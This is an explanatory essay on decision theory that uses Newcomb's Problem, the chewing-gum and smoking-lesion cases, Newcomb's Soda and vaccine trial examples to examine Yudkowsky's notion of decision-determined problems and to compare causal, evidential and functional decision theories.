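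Suppose she learns on Sunday that she will meet the predictor on Monday, and someone offers to sell her a device that will force her to take only the opaque box. Without the device, she expects to take both boxes and win $11,000 on average. With it, the predictor will almost certainly foresee that she takes one box, so she expects $990,000. If she cares only about her average winnings, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the device, provided she can buy it before the predictor examines her. After that, she would refuse it even if it were free, because it would only cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box.

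Suppose she learns on Sunday that she will decide on Monday whether to chew gum, and someone offers her a device that will stop her from chewing. The device would raise her risk of death by 10 percentage points if she has the gene and by 3 if she doesn't, so she would pay to avoid it. She doesn't need a device to make her chew either, since she already expects to want to chew on Monday.

An earlier offer wouldn't help, because whether people get CGTA doesn't depend on what they will do about gum. Even if her parents could have bound her to avoid gum before they conceived her, she would have been just as likely to inherit the gene. People who resolve to avoid gum might be less likely to be carriers, but then the resolution would only be evidence about the genes they already had.

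This contrast also suggests why Newcomb's Problem seems so much harder than the gum problem. Nozick thought anyone comparing such cases should explain that difference. A follower of CDT considering the gum problem on Sunday wants to chew, and she still wants to on Monday. In Newcomb's Problem, she would pay a fortune on Sunday for a device that makes her take one box, but if she can't buy one, she takes both on Monday. She can still deny that her willingness to pay on Sunday should affect her choice once the boxes are in front of her.

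Yudkowsky also considers what people in each problem would wish were different about themselves, a question that applies even to those who never had a chance to bind themselves. A carrier who chews gum has good reason to wish she lacked CGTA, since her risk would then be 8% instead of 89%. But she has no reason to wish for a different decision procedure, because with the same genes and a procedure that told her to avoid gum, her risk would be 99%. In Newcomb's Problem, someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty can reasonably wish she had been using a different procedure when the predictor examined her, since if it had led her to take one box, she would almost certainly have found a million dollars in it. In Yudkowsky's terms, CDT is reflectively consistent in the gum problem but not in Newcomb's Problem.

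## Can the record of who got what show that a problem is decision-determined?

The second gum study revealed the gene because carriers and non-carriers who made the same choice died at different rates. This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. If the record shows that people who made the same choice always got the same result, we would call the problem decision-determined. Yudkowsky rejects this test with a story about two vaccines.

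### The vaccine case

Suppose people have to choose between vaccines A and B, which protect equally well but make people ill. Everyone who took A was sick for a week, and everyone who took B was sick for a month. From this record, the length of the illness seems to depend only on the choice, and A seems better for everybody.

But there are two genotypes, GA and GB, and everyone who took B had GA. A person with GB would have been sick for only a day if she had taken B.

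| | Genotype GA | Genotype GB |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 7 days | 7 days |
| Take B | 30 days | 1 day (but nobody has tried it) |

The problem is not decision-determined, because the mechanism uses genotype to compute how long a person is sick. The record doesn't show this because it has no entries for GB people who took B, the only group that would reveal it. A single entry from that group would be enough to show it, which another million entries like the existing ones could not do.

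Suppose two people know everything in the table, including their own genotypes, and both take A and are sick for a week. The one with GA chose sensibly, because B would have made her sick for a month, but the one with GB chose foolishly, because B would have made her sick for only a day. Their entries in the record are identical, because a record of who got what doesn't include what would have happened if they had taken B.

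The GB person is foolish only because she knows the facts. If she had seen only the record, taking A would have been reasonable, and she would have lost six days because of bad information.

### Different payoffs for the same decision

The test also rejects some problems that are decision-determined. Yudkowsky's example is a Newcomb predictor that is right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the problem is decision-determined, even though some one-boxers leave with a million dollars and others with nothing.

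Yudkowsky therefore describes his criterion as "both stronger and weaker" than a rule that the same choice must always have brought the same payoff. It is stronger because it also covers choices that nobody of a given kind has made, so it rules out the vaccine case, and weaker because it lets chance affect the payoffs.

The test still fails if it asks for the same odds instead of the same payoffs, as the predictor that is always wrong about left-handed people and never about anyone else shows. If left-handed people are a tenth of the population and take one box as often as everyone else, about 90 of every 100 one-boxers find the million with either predictor, so the record of choices and payoffs is the same for both.

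An observer could tell the two predictors apart by noting who is left-handed or by watching the same people play many times. If the mistakes were random, any given one-boxer would find an empty box about one time in ten, while with the other predictor, left-handed one-boxers would find one every time. But as Hernán and Robins (2024) discuss in their textbook *Causal Inference*, studies that observe one person several times are informative only if earlier rounds don't affect later ones. A person can take a first vaccine only once, and somebody who found an empty box yesterday may choose differently today.

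### What the record leaves out

The record of who got what can mislead because of confounding, the bias that arises when a choice and its outcome share a cause. In an example from Hernán and Robins, physically fit people are more likely to work as firefighters and less likely to die, so a raw comparison makes firefighting look healthier than it is. The gene is a confounder in the gum story, and genotype is one in the vaccine story if it helps explain why only GA people took B.

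Effect modification means that the effect of a choice differs between groups. Switching from A to B adds 23 days of sickness for a person with GA and removes six for a person with GB. This is *qualitative* effect modification because the effects go in opposite directions. Hernán and Robins illustrate it with imaginary heart transplants in Zeus's family of twenty. A transplant raises the goddesses' risk of death from 40% to 60% and lowers the gods' from 60% to 40%, so half the family would die whether everyone had a transplant or nobody did.

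Tossing a coin to decide who gets which vaccine would remove the confounding, as it would with gum. But it wouldn't make the problem decision-determined, since B would still affect the two genotypes differently.

Effect modification is closer to what Yudkowsky's criterion excludes. If a choice affects people differently because of some trait of theirs, the mechanism uses more than their decisions. But a problem without effect modification can also fail the criterion. With the predictor that goes by education alone, taking both boxes gains everyone $1,000, but graduates get a million dollars less than non-graduates whichever choice they make. Checking whether a problem is decision-determined therefore requires comparing each decision's payoff across groups, as well as the difference in payoff between the decisions.

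Even then, a difference between groups may not show which feature the mechanism uses. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, the effect of a transplant seems to vary with a patient's nationality. Nationality itself has no influence on survival, but patients in Greece and Rome receive different standards of care.

The vaccine record's most serious defect is missing overlap: some kind of person never made one of the choices. Hernán and Robins call the opposite condition positivity, where every kind of person in the population has some chance of each treatment. Positivity would fail if doctors gave a transplant to every patient in critical condition, because there would be no similar patients without a transplant to compare them with. When there is overlap, researchers can correct for a measured confounder by comparing people who are alike in that respect. The second gum study could do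 this because some carriers avoided gum and some non-carriers chewed it. The vaccine record doesn't allow this comparison because no GB person took B.

A researcher who didn't know about the genotypes would miss the gap and see a complete record with two rows and no exceptions. She could collect data on age, diet and blood type and find that none of them mattered, but Hernán and Robins point out that measuring more traits can never prove that no unmeasured trait is having an effect. Conclusions from such records always need an assumption from outside the data.

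For the vaccines, that assumption might come from biology, and for a predictor it might come from inspecting how the predictor makes forecasts. Uniform results among many different kinds of people who had all tried both options would still be decent evidence that a problem was decision-determined. Philosophers rarely need such evidence, because whoever invents a dilemma can state its mechanism.

### A trial of the two vaccines

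A randomised trial would fill the empty cell. Yudkowsky doesn't describe one, so the following calculation is not his. Suppose half the participants have GA and half have GB, and a coin toss decides which vaccine each person gets. Everyone who gets A is sick for 7 days. Of those who get B, half are sick for 30 days and half for 1, which averages 15.5 days.

The trial removes the confounding and correctly shows that A is better on average, so a government that had to give everybody the same vaccine should choose A. But a GB person who took A because of this result would be sick for a week instead of a day.

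The headline result also depends on who takes part. If a proportion *g* of the participants have GA, B averages 1 + 29*g* days, which is less than 7 when *g* is below about 21%. A trial in a population with few GA people would therefore lead to the opposite recommendation, B, even though the vaccines work exactly as before. GA people who followed that recommendation would be sick for a month.

The individual results would show something the averages hide: everyone who got B would be sick for either a day or a month. This could happen because people's genes, or some other trait, determined how long they were sick, or because B gave everyone the same 50% chance of a month's illness. In the second case, the problem would be decision-determined. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers would have to test participants for the trait that might make the difference and look at each group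 separately.

Something similar happened with Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine. Its two main trials enrolled about 31,000 children and adolescents in Asia and Latin America (Esposito and Principi, 2026, *Dengue Vaccines in a Changing Epidemiological Landscape*). Across both trials, the vaccine was 60.3% effective against dengue with symptoms. Researchers later used a blood test to estimate which participants had had dengue before the trials. The vaccine protected those participants well for years, but participants who hadn't had dengue were more likely to be hospitalized with it if they had been vaccinated.

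| Participants with no earlier infection | Hospital cases per 1,000 vaccinated | Hospital cases per 1,000 given a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 years old | 79.8 | 44.1 |
| 9 or older | 21.1 | 16.4 |

The evidence of harm is stronger for the younger children. In the older group, vaccinated participants also had a higher estimated risk of severe dengue, but *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*, a review of the trials, notes that the confidence intervals are consistent with no effect.

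The leading explanation is that the vaccine acts like a silent first infection. A second infection, with a different type of the virus, tends to be more dangerous because antibodies left over from the first can help the virus enter cells. The World Health Organization now recommends Dengvaxia only for people with a laboratory-confirmed past infection. Past infection corresponds to the genotype in Yudkowsky's story, and to discover its role, researchers had to measure it as well as assign the vaccine by coin toss.

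### Assigning choices in Newcomb's Problem

Hernán and Robins argue that a causal question is vague until one says what the intervention is. In one of their examples, Zeus gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same weight by eating more and doesn't have a heart attack. So the effect of gaining 20 kilograms depends on how he gains it.

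"Making people take one box" is vague in the same way. A researcher could step in at 8AM, after the predictor has filled the boxes, and tell people which boxes to take. Or she could step in before 7AM and change what the predictor will find when it examines the people. A calculation, again not Yudkowsky's, shows that the two interventions have very different results.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong about what people would choose if left alone, and half of them would take one box. After the predictor has filled the boxes, a researcher tosses a coin for each person to decide whether that person takes one box or both. The coin tosses are independent of the forecasts, so about half the people in each group find the million. Those who take one box average $500,000, and those who take both average $501,000.

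The $1,000 difference is the gain that causal decision theory attributes to taking both boxes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that a trial of this kind gives a causal theorist the probabilities she needs, provided the predictor couldn't foresee how the coin would land. An evidential theorist doesn't need a trial, because she can watch people choose freely and record that one-boxers average $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000.

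The trial correctly measures the effect of the act, but it can't measure the effect of being someone who would choose that act. Because a coin assigns the acts, what people do is unrelated to the forecast, so a predictor that is never wrong about free choices matches only half of the assigned ones.

Trials can miss would-be choices in more ordinary settings too. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a "greedy casino" whose slot machines exploit gamblers' natural inclinations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives figures for two such machines. On either machine, gamblers win 15% of the time if they chose it themselves and 30% of the time if it was randomly assigned. The trial shows no difference between the machines. But if half the gamblers are drawn to each machine, the 30% must be an average of 15% for those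 assigned the machine they would have chosen and 45% for those assigned the other. A gambler should therefore notice which machine attracts her and play the other.

Bareinboim and colleagues recommend strategies that take a person's intended action into account, so researchers have to record that intention before they override it. In the Newcomb trial, these records would show that the opaque box held the million for people who had intended to take one box and was empty for people who had intended to take both, however the coin landed.

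Even this pattern wouldn't show that the problem is decision-determined. Suppose half the participants are graduates, all the graduates would take both boxes, and everyone else would take one. The predictor that looks only at education would then produce the same results, in the free choices as well as in the trial. As with the vaccines, there is no overlap, because no graduate freely takes one box.

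The researcher can separate the two predictors by tossing her coin earlier. Before 7AM, she fits half the people at random with a device that will make them take one box and the other half with a device that will make them take both.

| Average for one box / both boxes | Predictor that foresees decisions | Predictor that looks only at education |
|---|---|---|
| People choose freely | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,000 |
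| Coin toss after the prediction | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Coin toss before the prediction | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |

Only the early coin toss gives different results for the two predictors. A device doesn't change anybody's education, so the second predictor fills the same boxes as before. The timing of the coin toss would also make no difference in the gum problem.

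The early trial has its own weakness, because a predictor might detect devices perfectly and know nothing about how people choose without them. A better trial would change how people decide, perhaps by sending a random half of them to a course that argues persuasively for taking one box. MacDermott and colleagues propose a general version of this experiment, in which researchers randomly assign decision rules instead of acts. They say it would supply what people need to apply a form of causal decision theory in which they choose a rule as if in advance. A causal theorist can accept the results of such a trial, since the rule is in place before the forecast and can influence it in the ordinary way, but she can still say that they don't tell her what to do at 8AM.

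Functional decision theory relies on a counterfactual that is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a causal theorist imagines changing a physical fact, her act, while a functional theorist imagines changing a logical fact, the output of her decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the difference with two copies of a program, each of which must cooperate or defect. If a researcher rewrites one copy, the other still runs the original code, so the experiment shows only the physical effect of the change. The functional theorist wants to know what would happen if the same code had a different output wherever it ran.

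MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn this from observation and experiment. The researcher could rewrite both copies at once, but she would first have to decide that they count as the same procedure. That is easy to decide for identical programs but much harder for a person and a predictor that has studied that person, and randomization will not settle it.

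## What if the hidden feature also shapes the decision?

The CGTA gene gives its carriers a taste for gum and also makes them prone to abscesses. Because of the abscesses, the gum problem isn't decision-determined, so the gene and the choice are fairly easy to separate. They are harder to separate when a gene affects the outcome only because somebody has noticed what its carriers tend to choose.

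Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) discusses the genetic Newcomb problem, a dilemma of this kind that Caspar Oesterheld devised. The boxes hold the usual sums. A study has found that people with a certain gene tend to take one box, while people without it tend to take both. Omega reads the chooser's DNA instead of modeling her thinking, and puts the million in the opaque box if she has the gene.

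| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some people say the gene is just background, as in Solomon's Problem. Omega bases the money on a woman's DNA, much as her risk of abscesses depends on whether she has CGTA. A woman without the gene gets nothing by taking one box, so she should take both.

Others take one box because they think reading the gene is just Omega's way of predicting the decision. Every predictor has to examine something that exists before the choice, and few one-boxers object when Omega uses a brain scan. If the gene is as good a guide as a scan, they see no reason to treat the two cases differently.

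Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "predictor-like" things from "lesion-like" ones. A predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while a lesion that causes cancer does neither. The genetic problem fits neither category well, because Omega is trying to predict her choice but its method does not follow her reasoning.

### From a loose correlation to a perfect one

Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people have the gene. 90% of those with the gene take one box, and 90% of those without it take both. Then 450 people with the gene and 50 without it take one box. Nine in ten one-boxers find the million, so average winnings are the same as with a predictor that makes random mistakes 10% of the time.

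But these mistakes aren't random. The 50 one-boxers without the gene are like the left-handed people whom an earlier predictor always got wrong, so the problem isn't decision-determined. A stronger correlation would make such people rarer, but the problem still wouldn't be decision-determined as long as any could exist.

A perfect correlation could be an accident. Perhaps nobody without the gene has ever taken one box, though somebody could. As in the vaccine record, that combination would be possible but untested, so the problem still wouldn't be decision-determined.

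Or perhaps the gene forces its carriers to take one box, and its absence forces everyone else to take both. Then no two people could make the same decision if only one of them had the gene. Everyone who takes one box must get $1,000,000, and everyone who takes both must get $1,000.

Yudkowsky's definition doesn't clearly settle this case. A mechanism described in terms of a gene refers to something other than the agent's decision-type. But replacing "has the gene" with "is the type who takes one box" throughout would not change the payoffs.

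In the online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, Pallas defends the evidential answer with a similar case. An infallible predictor announces that everyone who presses button A has a gene that lets them live to 100, and that everyone who presses button B has a gene that kills them at about 40. Pallas would press A, and says that people in this game can choose their genes in the only sense in which they ever choose anything.

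One reader replied that the announcement might be reliable for several reasons, and that the right response depends on which is true:

- The predictor might offer the game only to people whose way of deciding already matches their genes. Pressing A would then be a free gene test, but it wouldn't cure anybody.
- The predictor might interfere with people's answers. Someone with the bad gene would find herself pressing B, whatever she had resolved to do.
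- The predictor might foresee people's answers and alter their genes to match. Only in this case did the reader see a good reason to commit to A.

The correlation is perfect in all of these cases, so we can't tell from its strength whether the gene is background. We also need to know whether people have the gene because of how they will decide. If the predictor alters genes to match its forecasts, the game is clearly decision-determined. Yudkowsky allows a mechanism to store values along the way, and the altered gene stores the forecast just as the opaque box does in Newcomb's Problem.

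### Who took part in the study?

In the genetic Newcomb problem, Omega needs a study to find out which gene to read. Treutlein reports an argument by Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of timeless decision theory. Suppose Omega searches for genes that correlate with particular ways of deciding, and some of the people it studies follow UDT. Those people's genes will correlate with one-boxing if UDT recommends one box, and the same genes will correlate with two-boxing if it recommends both.

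A follower of UDT therefore has a reason to take one box, because her theory's recommendation helps determine how Omega interprets her genes. The study works as an indirect simulation of her reasoning. CGTA is different because nobody looked for a gene common among gum-chewers and then arranged for its carriers to get abscesses. CGTA would do the same harm whatever any decision theory recommended about gum. Dai's argument also doesn't apply to anyone whose way of reasoning was absent from the study.

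Pallas makes a related point about the gum story. If the people in the study didn't know of a link between gum and a gene, none of them avoided gum because chewing it would be bad news about their genes. The study therefore has no data on people who abstain for that reason, and someone who does so learns nothing from it about whether she has CGTA. Pallas agrees that she should chew.

But suppose the people in the study knew everything Pallas knows, some of them reasoned as she does, and carriers still chewed far more often than other people. Pallas then thinks she should abstain. Between these extremes, the more the participants resembled her, the better evidence her abstaining is that she isn't a carrier. A dilemma that replaces the gene with a drink also raises the question of whether a correlation could survive among people who all reasoned carefully about it.

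### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky describes Newcomb's Soda as a converse of Newcomb's Problem. A volunteer in a double-blind trial drinks one of two sodas and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Chocolate Soda gives her a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda gives her a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is entirely subconscious, so she can learn about it only by seeing which ice cream she picks.

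A pseudo-random procedure gives half the volunteers Chocolate Soda and the other half Vanilla Soda. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

An evidential theorist calculates as follows:

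- Chocolate ice cream: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla ice cream: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate, while a causal theorist eats vanilla because the ice cream can't change which soda he drank and eating vanilla earns him an extra $1,000. The figures are the same as in Newcomb's Problem with a 90% accurate predictor, but Yudkowsky thinks the causal theorist is right this time.

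His argument again uses binding resolutions. Before a follower of EDT drinks anything, her resolution about ice cream is no evidence about which soda she will get. She expects $501,000 if she binds herself to eat vanilla and $500,000 if she binds herself to eat chocolate. So she would like to bind herself to vanilla beforehand, though she would choose chocolate once she had drunk the soda. She is in the same position as a follower of CDT who, before meeting Newcomb's predictor, wishes she could bind herself to take one box.

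Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's Problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. He admits that the sample is tiny, but all three one-boxers ended up making the choices they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

These answers also count against a theory Nozick proposed in 1993, that people weigh causal and evidential value together. Suppose someone gives evidential value a weight of *w* and causal value a weight of 1 − *w*. In both puzzles, the evidential difference between the options is $799,000 and the causal difference is $1,000 the other way. On this theory, she should take one box and eat chocolate if *w* is above 0.00125, and take both boxes and eat vanilla if it is below, so no fixed weight leads her to take one box and eat vanilla.

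Pallas defends eating chocolate by supposing a stronger correlation, one that holds 999,999 times in a million. Pallas calculates that someone who played a million times and always ate chocolate would then win $999,999,000,000, while someone who always ate vanilla would win $1,001,000,000, about 1/999 as much. If the correlation were perfect, eating vanilla would win only $1,000 every time.

This calculation conflicts with the way the trial assigns the sodas. A person who always eats chocolate still gets Chocolate Soda only half the time, so over a million rounds she should expect about $500 billion, compared with $501 billion if she always ate vanilla. The correlation can hold across a group whose members give in to their desires, but not for somebody who chooses the same ice cream every time.

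A reader of Pallas's essay made a similar objection. If many volunteers had followed EDT or CDT, they would have chosen their ice cream regardless of the soda, and the 90% figures wouldn't have appeared, so anyone who follows either theory must be unusual among the volunteers. Pallas replied that the soda might influence which decision theory people find convincing, with Chocolate Soda turning them into evidential theorists.

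The story doesn't rule out the soda influencing the decision, and Yudkowsky finds it plausible that people would rationalise choosing whichever flavour they wanted. But this possibility helps only people who haven't yet settled on a decision theory. Someone who settled on one before the trial and sticks to it chooses independently of the soda.

### Is the soda a property of the agent or a matter of chance?

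People inherit their genes long before they think about gum, but the volunteers get their sodas during the trial. Since Yudkowsky allows chance steps in a mechanism, one might count the soda as such a step and call Newcomb's Soda decision-determined.

Whether that is right depends on when the dilemma begins. If it begins when the volunteer sees the ice cream, the soda already in her body is as much a background feature as a gene. Of two people who eat chocolate, one can then receive $1,000,000 and the other nothing because of what they drank earlier, so the problem isn't decision-determined.

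If the dilemma begins before she drinks, everyone faces the same odds. We can then treat her decision as a disposition that covers what she would choose after drinking either soda.

| Disposition | After Chocolate Soda | After Vanilla Soda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |
| Eats what the soda makes her want | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Always eats chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

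These averages are the same for everybody, so the problem is decision-determined on this description. Vanilla is the better choice on either description. The table leaves out the 90% figures because they describe which people eat each flavour, not what they gain from eating it.

The definition therefore needs to restrict what counts as chance. Otherwise, somebody could say that chocolate ice cream gives everyone a 90% chance of a million dollars, and the problem would seem to reward chocolate. A random event should count as a chance step only if any influence it has on the decision comes through the payoffs the agent is weighing. A predictor's random mistakes meet this condition, but the soda doesn't if the decision is simply which ice cream to eat. Yudkowsky doesn't state this restriction in his definition, but later in the monograph he sets a similar requirement for causal diagrams, that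 the random influences on different variables be independent of each other.

In Treutlein's own puzzle, Coin Flip Creation, a coin flip determines the whole decision. Omega tells someone that it flipped a coin on the day it created her. If the coin landed heads, Omega made her a person who would take one box in this problem, and put the million in. If it landed tails, Omega made her a person who would take both, and put nothing in. Treutlein thinks she should take one box, because she can then be certain of the million. He expects CDT and TDT to recommend taking both boxes, since neither her act nor her reasoning can influence the coin.

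The restriction on chance excludes this case because the coin affects both the box and the decision. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's definition, read literally, seems to include it, since everyone who takes one box gets the million and the mechanism uses no gene or other trait.

In Treutlein's second version, Omega flips the coin and creates the person as before, but then simulates her decision and fills the box according to the result. He suspects that UDT would now recommend taking one box, and finds it strange that the advice would change when the payoffs and the correlation haven't. Yudkowsky's criterion gives a reason to treat the versions differently. In the second, the coin affects the money only through the decision, like a gene whose only effect is to give people a taste for gum.

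One critic objected to the original puzzle by imagining three gurus who each teach children a different theory: CDT, EDT or a theory like TDT. Each guru has two pupils, one that Omega created after heads and one it created after tails. Whatever the guru teaches, one pupil wins $1 million and the other wins $1,000. The tails pupil who learned EDT tries to take one box but mysteriously takes both.

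Treutlein replied that Omega might instead have made the tails children unable to find EDT convincing, in which case they would do what they meant to do. He also rejected the complaint that people in his puzzle have no real choice, arguing that physics determines everybody's choices anyway.

His reply makes the story coherent, but it doesn't show that EDT is good advice. If no teaching can change what the children do, we can't use their winnings to judge which theory is worth teaching. The same is true in the second version. The mysterious tails child is easier to classify. Yudkowsky counts whatever the agent controls as a decision. If something like a brain seizure changes her act, he treats it as a separate step in the mechanism. On that view, the tails child decided to take one box and got $1,000, while a heads child made the same decision and got $1,000,000.

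### The tickle defence

Yudkowsky made the desire in Newcomb's Soda subconscious because a follower of EDT who could feel it could work out, before choosing, which soda she had probably drunk. She would then learn little more from her choice. This is the idea behind the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The "tickle" is the inclination that an agent notices in herself.

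The usual test case is the smoking lesion, the version of Solomon's Problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In their account, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get fatal cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion and refraining a sure sign of its absence, smoking would have the same evidential value as taking two boxes with a 99% accurate predictor, and refraining would have the same evidential value as taking one box. An agent following standard EDT would therefore refrain.

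Now suppose that she notices a strong urge to smoke, and that 90% of people with this urge have the lesion. Suppose also that the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. Then, among people who have the urge,

P(lesion | urge, smokes) = P(lesion | urge, refrains) = 0.9.

Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8% whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking is worth $109,000, so EDT now agrees with CDT that she should smoke. Statisticians say that the urge "screens off" the act from the lesion, because once she knows she has the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

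This defence works only if she can observe the inclination and the lesion affects her choice entirely through it. Pallas objects that it replaces the original puzzle with an easier one, in which the gene causes an urge instead of a choice. Treutlein accepts that someone who knows her own desires learns nothing more by acting, but thinks someone who doesn't know them should still treat her act as evidence.

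Eells's answer for agents with poor self-knowledge is called the meta-tickle defence. Such an agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders. She repeats this until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky complains that the procedure is complicated and might never finish.

Philosophers are still debating the defence. Some argue that it fails, using mathematical models of deliberation in which an agent repeatedly revises her beliefs about what she will do. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it succeeds given an adequate account of rational deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

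### Two sets of desires

The lesion is supposed to influence the agent's choice without her knowing whether she has it. To make sense of this, Yudkowsky and Soares give her one of two utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. She can't tell which utility function she has, even though she uses it to decide.

Fiona, the functional decision theorist, might therefore be running either of two decision procedures, one for each set of desires. Suppose she has the lesion. She asks what would happen if her current procedure recommended smoking, and what would happen if it recommended refraining. Neither supposition changes whether she has the lesion, so she keeps its probability at *p* in both.

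Let *q* be the probability that she would smoke if she had the other set of desires. Her expected values are:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is $1,000,000 multiplied by her 1% chance of avoiding cancer if she has the lesion, and the $990,000 is $1,000,000 multiplied by her 99% chance if she doesn't. The second half of each line is the same because, if she lacks the lesion, the other procedure controls what she does. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, which is less than the full $1,000 because she isn't sure that the procedure she is considering is in control. If *p* is one half, her expected gain is $500.

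So Fiona smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's Problem. When she imagines her procedure giving a different answer, she imagines a different forecast from the predictor, but no change in whether she has the lesion. This result depends on the model's assumption that she has an accurate account of what her procedure influences.

Eells objected that the example looks contrived once someone spells it out fully, since people normally know what they want when they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the example treats EDT unfairly. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke. People with and without the lesion would behave alike, so an evidential theorist would have no correlation to worry about.

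The correlation can be real only if a follower of EDT lives among people who decide in some other way. She must also be unaware of this, because otherwise she would have no reason to think their record applied to her. In effect, the result comes from her being misinformed rather than from her theory.

This complaint defends EDT against the charge of foolishness more convincingly than the tickle defence does, because the agent needs to know only how other people decide, not what she secretly wants. But it doesn't make the problem decision-determined, because the lesion still affects the outcome directly, as CGTA does.

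Yudkowsky and Soares say they discuss the smoking lesion only for its historical importance, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. They prefer to test EDT with a dilemma about a blackmail letter, in which followers of EDT pay the blackmailer even if they know themselves perfectly.

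## Which theory does best on which class of problems?

Causal decision theory (CDT) gives advice that most people accept about gum, smoking and ice cream. Yudkowsky argues that no theory can do better than CDT on a large class of ordinary problems, which he calls action-determined. He objects that CDT also gives advice about problems outside that class, where other agents can do better.

### Action-determined problems

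A problem is action-determined if its mechanism uses nothing about the agent except the actions she has already taken. A vending machine, for example, releases a drink after someone presses a button, regardless of who she is or what she was thinking, and it does not respond to a press she has yet to make.

Action-determined problems are a proper subset of decision-determined problems. Wherever the mechanism uses "the action the agent took", one can substitute "the sort of choice the agent makes" without changing anyone's outcome. The reverse substitution doesn't always work, because a mechanism might use a choice before the agent has made it. In Newcomb's Problem, the standard example, the predictor fills the opaque box at 7AM according to a choice the agent won't make until 8AM, so there is not yet any action for the mechanism to use instead.

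Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's Problem, instead of acting at 7AM, watches the chooser take her boxes and adds the million before she opens them if she took only one. The problem then belongs to the smaller class of action-determined problems, and Yudkowsky points out that every decision theorist would take one box. Each decision still pays what it does with an infallible predictor at 7AM, so a causal theorist changes her advice because of the timing, not the payoffs.

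No agent can expect to outperform a causal agent on an action-determined problem. The mechanism responds to an agent's choice only after she has acted, so all the influence her choice has is causal, and a causal agent takes all of it into account. Suppose that pressing a left-hand button pays $40 on average and pressing a right-hand one pays $60. A causal agent who knows this presses the right-hand button. Any other agent also has to press one of the two, so however she decides, she can't expect to get more than $60 on average.

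The causal agent also has no reason to pay for a device that binds her in advance. The device could only make her do what she would do anyway or something worse, and the mechanism does not respond to the device itself.

Sjölander has a more formal result of this kind. He measures a decision theory by the average utility of a population in which an outside intervention has made everybody follow it. By this measure, his personal decision theory, a close relative of CDT, is optimal under certain assumptions, mainly that people have accurate models of their situation and that their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do.

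These assumptions allow people to differ in their genes, so causal reasoning can be the best policy in some problems that are not action-determined. In the gum problem, for example, chewing is better for both carriers and non-carriers. But a predictor can violate the second assumption. If a whole population took up one-boxing before the predictor examined them, they would gain from its forecasts as well as from their acts.

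### Gloria

Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who handles decision-determined problems the way a causal agent handles action-determined ones. She knows the odds of each payoff for anyone who makes a given decision, and she chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff. If two decisions tie, she takes the alphabetically first one.

If a Newcomb predictor is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random, taking one box yields $900,000 on average and taking both yields $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. An evidential theorist would calculate the same figures, but she would treat the 90% as the proportion of one-boxers who find the million, whereas Gloria treats it as the chance that the mechanism gives to anyone who takes one box. The proportion and the chance can differ. In Newcomb's Soda, 90% of the people who ate chocolate ice cream won the million, but a policy of eating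 chocolate gives a volunteer only a 50% chance of it, so Gloria would eat vanilla.

Yudkowsky also imagines a causal agent, Randy, who watches Gloria leave $1,000 behind and concludes that she must think her choice puts money in the other box. Randy would have to believe this before he took one box himself, but Gloria doesn't have to. She could be a short computer program that reads a small file describing the problem, lists each decision with its average payoff, and prints the best one.

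No agent can do better on average than Gloria in a decision-determined problem. Any decision another agent makes is already on Gloria's list, and it gives that agent the same odds it would give her. This result nearly follows from her description, since Yudkowsky gives her the correct list and has her choose the best item on it. It is more informative about causal agents, who may have the same list and still choose an item worth $799,000 less.

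A causal agent can do as well as Gloria by binding herself in advance, though she may have to pay to do so. Gloria does better when they learn that they are in Newcomb's Problem only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Gloria then takes one box without having planned to, and the predictor will usually have foreseen it.

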